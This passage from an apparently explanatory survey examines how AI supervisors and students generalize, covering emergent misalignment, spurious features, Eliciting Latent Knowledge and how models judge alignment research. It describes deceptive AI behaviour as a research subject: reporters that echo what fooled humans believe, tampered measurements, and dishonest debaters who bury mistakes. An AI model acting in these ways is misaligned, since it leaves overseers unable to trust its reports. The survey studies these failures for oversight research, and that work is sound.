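In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, sarcasm and similar personas in four models. Directly strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs written from the same material did.

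*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains the spread of harmful answers by a prompt's distance from the training data. The paper used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Both figures are based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-fitting layer, so distance predicts single answers less well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also predicted alignment scores from activations recorded before the narrow training.

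Format also affected the spread. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content, and the code versions reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The test questions were closer to requests for advice. By contrast, prompting a model to act evil produced harmful answers with no consistent relation to distance, and they take this as evidence against the persona account.

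The two accounts may be compatible. A persona could determine what the model does, while distance from the training data determines how active the persona is. In both sets of experiments, the relevant similarity was in the model before the harmful training started, just as SentenceBERT could link film reviews before the two-word rule labelled any of them.

Distance is also an incomplete explanation. Adding a random token to a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, and distance did not reliably predict those changes. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment depended heavily on minor properties of the training text. Response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still described the reason for such broad generalization as contested.

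### When self-training removes a spurious feature

Unlabelled data can sometimes correct a wrong similarity. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) studies a classifier that adds up evidence from a real signal and a spurious feature. The spurious feature predicts the label in the labelled data but is random noise in the unlabelled data. During self-training, the classifier updates its pseudolabels at every step.

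Training minimises exp(−|score|), which is low when the classifier is confident in either class. If the signal alone gives an input a score of 3, far from the boundary at 0, its loss is 0.050. If the spurious feature then adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average loss rises to 0.081, because noise towards the boundary raises the loss more than equal noise away from it lowers it. Training therefore reduces the weight on the spurious feature.

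The effect reverses near the boundary. An input with a signal score of 0 has a loss of 1, and the same noise lowers the average loss to 0.52 by pushing the score away from 0 in either direction. On such inputs, training increases the weight on the spurious feature. The net effect depends on how many inputs the signal already places far from the boundary.

Chen and colleagues prove that self-training removes a classifier's reliance on the spurious feature if the classifier starts out accurate enough on the unlabelled data and doesn't rely on that feature too much. The signal must also separate the classes well, and the inputs must range smoothly from those classified with high confidence to those classified with low confidence. Without that range, the high-confidence inputs have almost no effect on training, and a few low-confidence ones can increase the reliance even when the total loss is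 small.

| Task and spurious feature | Accuracy before self-training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender in portraits, hair colour | 81% | 88% |
| Ten digits, colour matches label 95% of the time | 82% | 91% |
| Ten digits, colour matches label 97% of the time | 72% | 67% |
| Two groups of digits, colour | 94% | 96% |

The accuracies are for new data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. In the ten-digit task, raising the original correlation by two percentage points changed a nine-point gain into a five-point loss.

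This result seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that balanced data reduced the gain from a biased supervisor. One likely reason is that their supervisor's labels stay fixed. In self-training, the labels improve as the classifier stops using the spurious feature, so an early mistake on a minority input doesn't have to stay in the training data.

### Signs that can expose the failure

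A student can have low training error and stable answers even when it has learned the wrong similarity. Its self-training loss can also fall while it relies more on a spurious feature. A few true labels from T are more informative. If the student is wrong on 20% of T, a random sample of 14 labeled inputs has a 96% chance of including at least one of its mistakes. But a random sample can easily miss a rare group. If the student fails only on a group that makes up 1% of T, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including no member of that group. Labels chosen because they are easy to obtain may miss the group altogether.

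We can also train students with different features on the same pseudolabels and compare their answers on T. With two classes, if two students disagree on 30% of T, at least one of them is wrong on at least 15% of it. The comparison doesn't show which one, and it can't reveal mistakes they share, which may be many if the models had similar pretraining. Clymer and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model tended to succeed and fail under the same shifts, with a correlation of 0.90 between their accuracies.

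Comparing supervisors also cannot determine which answers are true. Li and Cai prove this with two cases in which the inputs and the supervisors' outputs are identical but the true answers differ. Let u, z and v be independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1. One supervisor outputs 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z.

| True answer | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
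|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training the student hurts in the first world and helps in the second. A developer can't tell from unlabelled data which world is the real one, however much they have. Adding a second supervisor, which outputs −2u + z − v, doesn't change this, because its disagreement with the first supervisor is also the same in both worlds.

True labels can show how much weight each supervisor should get. For the linear students that Li and Cai study, the number of labels needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how much their known training methods already reveal, not on how many features the student has. A small labelled sample is therefore useful even for a large student, provided that someone can label inputs from the region where the supervisors may be wrong.

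## Tasks that no human can evaluate

In every case so far, somebody had true labels for T, the uncovered inputs, and could check whether the student was right. A developer may have no such labels if, for example, they want a model to judge whether a plan for controlling more capable AI systems will work. The weak supervisor is then a person, S contains the questions people can answer reliably, and T contains the rest. Coverage expansion would be most useful on the questions in T, but nobody can measure it there directly.

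### Finding an answer and checking one

A task can be too hard for people to solve and still be easy to label. Mathematicians failed for more than 160 years to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. An AI-assisted proof was announced in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that the proof is in Lean, so a program can check every step and nobody has to trust the model that found it. Mathematicians only have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and that statement is far shorter than the proof.

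| Task | Can people find the answer? | Can anyone check an answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two long numbers | yes | yes |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | not without AI in over 160 years | yes, by computer |
| Forecasting next year's unemployment rate | roughly | yes, a year later |
| Choosing the safety research plan that will prevent more harm | specialists disagree | not reliably |

*Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists expertise, cost and time as limits on human evaluation. If cost is the only obstacle, specialists can label a random sample of T, and the developer can use it to estimate the student's error. A forecast can be labelled once the outcome is known, though perhaps too late for the decision that depended on it. Evaluation is hardest when no amount of money or time would produce a reliable label.

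### An argument in four premises

We can write the case for trusting a student on T as an argument with four premises.

| Premise | How to test it | Does the test need true answers on T? |
|---|---|---|
| Most labels on S are right | Specialists recheck a random sample of S | no |
| The student fits those labels | Compare its answers with labels held back from training | no |
| The student answers alike on inputs it treats as similar | Reword questions from S and T, and count changed answers | no |
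| True answers on T follow the same similarity | Compare the true answers to uncovered questions with those to similar covered ones | yes |

If all four conditions hold, and nearly every uncovered question resembles some covered ones, the student is mostly right on T. The expansion theorem from the film review example is a precise version of this argument.

Suppose specialists recheck 200 labels from S and find 10 wrong, which puts the error rate on S between about 3% and 9%. The student agrees with 94% of held-out labels, and rewording a question from T changes the student's answer 1% of the time. A student that is right on 95% of T could produce all these results, and so could one that is right on 20%. If the student gives each question in T the answer that is correct for its neighbours in S, its accuracy on T is the share of questions in T that have the same true answer as those neighbours,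 and none of these tests measures that share.

A developer can also check whether each uncovered question is close to any covered ones, for example by comparing the model's internal activations. A question far from everything in S is a reason for caution. But closeness shows only that the student treats two questions alike, and, as with the logic functions, two rules can agree on every covered input and disagree on all the others.

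Support for the last premise therefore has to come from outside the task, either from an understanding of what training produces or from similar tasks that do have labels. Engineers use similar indirect evidence when they test a scale model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel, but they also have a theory of which differences between the scale model and the aircraft matter. Nobody has an equally reliable theory for language models.

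### Two reporters that agree wherever people judge well

In their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by operating the vault's machinery and predicting what the cameras will show. Developers train a reporter, an added component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can supply correct answers whenever a person can tell from the cameras. But a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of a camera. The system's internal state may reflect the swap even though the person sees nothing wrong.

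Training could produce a reporter that is either a direct translator, which gives the answer the system's internal state implies, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after watching the footage.

| What happened | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief took it, and the camera shows an empty stand | no | no | no |
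| A thief took it, and the camera shows a picture of it | none | no | yes |

Both reporters fit every label and can give stable answers when a question is reworded. They differ in which cases they treat as similar. The human simulator groups the swapped diamond with the real one because the footage looks the same. The direct translator groups it with the empty stand because the diamond is gone in both cases.

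Labelling mistakes can favour the human simulator. Suppose developers collect 10,000 labels, and in 100 of those cases the footage fooled the person labelling it. A perfect direct translator contradicts those 100 labels, while a perfect human simulator contradicts none, so choosing the reporter that best fits the labels selects the human simulator. Removing the 100 labels would leave the two reporters tied, but letting people skip cases they doubt wouldn't remove them, because a person fooled by the footage has no doubts.

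Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several changes to training that might favour the direct translator, such as a penalty on complexity, and look for a case where each would fail. A direct translator has to convert the system's concepts into human ones, which may become more complicated as the system's concepts move further from ours. A human simulator needs a model of human reasoning, which need not become more complicated as the system grows. The penalty could therefore select the direct translator in a less capable system and the human simulator in a more capable one, so success in early experiments would be misleading.

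The report looks for a method that works even in the worst case. Its counterexamples prove that failure is possible but don't estimate how likely it is. An optimist can accept all of them and still expect ordinary training to produce a direct translator.

### What a pretrained model may already know

Burns and colleagues, who had GPT-2-level models supervise GPT-4, suggest one reason for such optimism is that a strong pretrained model already represents many of the concepts we care about, so the weak labels only have to pick out the right one. GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap on language tasks when an extra term in the loss rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. Larger students also agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, though we might expect the opposite if students were learning to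 simulate the supervisor.

The researchers describe two ways in which the experiment may be easier than the real problem. First, GPT-4's pretraining data included a great deal of human writing about tasks like these, which may have made the right concept unusually easy to pick out, whereas nobody has written correct answers to questions that no human can answer. Second, a small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to imitate. Human mistakes may be easier, because a model trained on human writing has had extensive practice at predicting what people would say, including when they are wrong.

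The confidence term also helps only if the student's own grouping of inputs is better than the supervisor's labels, so it can't be evidence that the grouping is better. If the student has grouped questions by what people believe, the term makes it more confident in the wrong answers.

The experiment therefore supports the claim that imperfect labels can pick out a concept the supervisor applies poorly when other people apply that concept well and have written about it.

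### Rehearsals that withhold labels people do have

Developers can simulate a task that no human can evaluate by hiding labels that exist, training a student without them, and then using them to score its answers. The earlier experiments on easy and hard questions did this. Bowman and colleagues reported a similar test in their 2022 paper *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight*. People without specialist knowledge answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and the researchers scored them against known answers. People using the chatbot did substantially better than either the people or the chatbot alone.

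Suppose a training method succeeds in 20 out of 20 rehearsals. If the rehearsals were a random sample of the tasks we care about, we could be 95% confident that the method fails on at most 14% of those tasks. But every rehearsal uses a task that somebody can label, so the sample excludes the tasks that nobody can. The 14% bound also assumes that the developer chose the method in advance. If ten useless methods each have a 10% chance of passing a rehearsal by luck, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes.

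A rehearsal is more informative when it includes cases that would fool the supervisor. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets with such cases. Each example comes with several measurements that normally reveal whether some event occurred. In some examples the measurements are all positive because the event occurred, and in others because they were tampered with. A method has to separate these two groups without labels that distinguish them, as in the problem of the picture in the vault. The paper's methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best possible performance.

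These datasets test the right distinction, but their designers had to know what tampering looks like to create it. A capable system could mislead people in ways nobody has thought to include.

### Probes trained on easy questions

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations, and it can be used to look for information missing from the model's answer. In their 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested whether probes could find correct answers inside models that were giving wrong ones. They fine-tuned the models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared instead.

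They trained probes on prompts that mentioned Alice and tested them on prompts that mentioned Bob, where a probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would have failed. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the model's own answers on truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. For example, if the model's own answers scored 0.90 with Alice and 0.30 with Bob, recovering 75% of the difference would mean a score of 0.75.

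This is direct evidence that labels on easy questions can locate knowledge a model uses on harder ones, even when its output is wrong. But the researchers had trained the same models to give correct answers in Alice's prompts, which may have kept the truth easy to find. Bob's errors were also artificial. People could work out or look up every correct answer, so the experiment does not distinguish a probe for the truth from one for what a well-informed person would believe.

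This ambiguity is easier to see in probes trained without labels. One method searches for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers, as a direction representing truth would. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in 2023 that other features can satisfy this condition equally well. When they added a fictional character's opinion to the prompts, the method often found the opinion instead of the truth.

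Mallen and colleagues also trained a detector that flagged untruthful behaviour from unusual activations, with an AUROC of 0.95. A developer could use such a detector to decide when to abstain. But a correct answer to an entirely new kind of question might also produce unusual activations.

### Moving questions from T to S

Another approach helps people label questions that they could not label alone. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read the stories and quote from them. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help.

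If debate makes a judge's answer to a question reliable, that question moves from T to S, and fewer questions depend on coverage expansion. The new labels must still satisfy the premise that most labels on S are right. Here 12% of the human judges' answers were wrong, presumably often because the false argument was more persuasive. A student trained on these labels could learn to recognise persuasive answers as well as true ones.

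The stories also made checking unusually easy, because a debater could point to a passage that settled the question. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with other methods on a wider range of tasks. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters had the text, but the results were mixed on the other tasks.

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a deeper problem, which is that a dishonest debater can offer a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can locate. If one of the argument's 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge can examine 10 at random, the judge has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to show the judge why.

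A developer could also extend S gradually. People would use the current model's help to check questions slightly harder than those they already handle, then train the next model on the results. Small steps worked for the rotated digits and for the sums that grew to 100 digits, as long as each step lost very little accuracy. But developers can measure the loss per step only while somebody can still grade the answers, and after that they have to assume it stays the same. A calculator could confirm the 100-digit sums, but in AI safety research, the people and models checking the answers might all miss a new kind of mistake that appears at a later step.

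### How well models judge alignment research

Several AI companies hope to automate research on AI safety, so judging this research is an important example of a task that a weak supervisor cannot label. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models choose between research proposals. No answer key exists, so it compared the models' choices with those of experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts about problems in AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four researchers assessed the proposals for each prompt, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched those of the other pair.

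| Researcher's stated confidence | Weak | Medium | Strong | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Only strongly confident preferences after discussion were clearly better than chance (50%). Baig and colleagues therefore kept a pair of proposals only if a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen label on these pairs 77% of the time.

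This filter leaves out the least certain cases, as the confidence threshold does for a small model's answers. TASTE therefore tests models on comparisons that humans judge relatively well, and the comparisons it excludes are closer to the real T.

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 60% at its maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models scored at least about 41%, and none was distinguishable from chance. No model came close to the 77% estimated for researchers. The benchmark is too small to rank models with similar scores. A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, and the benchmark's 92 pairs are not fully independent because they share proposals.

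Some of the models' mistakes came from a spurious feature, which was how well a proposal answered its prompt. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on this, but when the models compared two proposals for one prompt, their written justifications suggested that the prompt drove 42% of their predictions. Removing the prompt raised accuracy on these comparisons by 17 percentage points, although there were only 18 of them. The models may have relied on this feature because answering the request is a good sign of quality in most of the work they do for people.

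Baig and colleagues also gave models examples of the researchers' preferences, a small test of whether labels spread from covered to uncovered comparisons. The examples helped some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Claude Opus 5. The models often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model could fit the examples this way without getting better at recognising a good proposal.

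Models do much better on questions that experiments can settle. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them choose a series of experiments, which a fixed coding agent then ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt by human experts on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, as measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on a held-out benchmark and on larger models.

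The contrast is consistent with the difference between solving and labelling, but missing labels may not fully explain it. In TasteVal, a model can learn from each experiment before choosing the next, while TASTE requires a judgement based on the text of two proposals. A reader of *TASTE* objected in a comment that neither the models nor the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the models used little text for reasoning and had no web search. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal.

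More time would resolve only some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to classify the causes. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one had missed relevant earlier work. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. A better reader can correct a misreading, but an expectation about future AI systems may remain untestable for years, and a difference in priorities may have no single correct answer for a student to find.

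Even a high score on TASTE would not distinguish between the two reporters, and beyond a certain point a higher score can mean worse judgement. Suppose each pair has a truly better proposal, the researchers' labels identify it 80% of the time, and a model identifies it 95% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs. The model agrees with the labels when both are right or both are wrong, so it scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 77%. A model that perfectly predicted the researchers' preferences would score 100% but be right on only 80% of pairs.

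### How much trust the indirect evidence can support

Optimists and sceptics can accept all these results and still disagree about the missing premise. Optimists expect a capable model to naturally group questions by their true answers, because the same facts help it predict many different things. They can point to the quirky models, in which probes found correct answers when the models gave wrong ones. They also don't need to rely on coverage expansion alone, since debate, probes and comparisons between differently trained models could each catch mistakes that the others miss.

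Sceptics answer that grouping questions by what humans believe is also natural for a model trained on human writing, and that human feedback rewards whatever people find convincing. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets their errors go undetected. Chen and colleagues regard their results as evidence that automation may soon be practical for failures that benchmarks can measure, which is compatible with that warning.

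How much this disagreement matters depends on what a developer does with the answers. If a right answer does as much good as a wrong one does harm, acting on a model's advice is beneficial on average whenever the model is right more than half the time. A model that suggests which experiment to run next may be close to this case, since the experiment will expose many bad suggestions. If a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might when a model certifies a more powerful system as safe, the model must be right more than 99% of the time. Rehearsals on other tasks can hardly establish that reliability for a task without labels.

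Asking a model more questions does not necessarily reduce the risk that all its answers are wrong. If its mistakes were independent and each of 20 answers had a 5% chance of being wrong, all 20 would almost never be wrong together. But if every answer depends on the same similarity, and that similarity has a 5% chance of being the wrong one, there is a 5% chance that all 20 are wrong.
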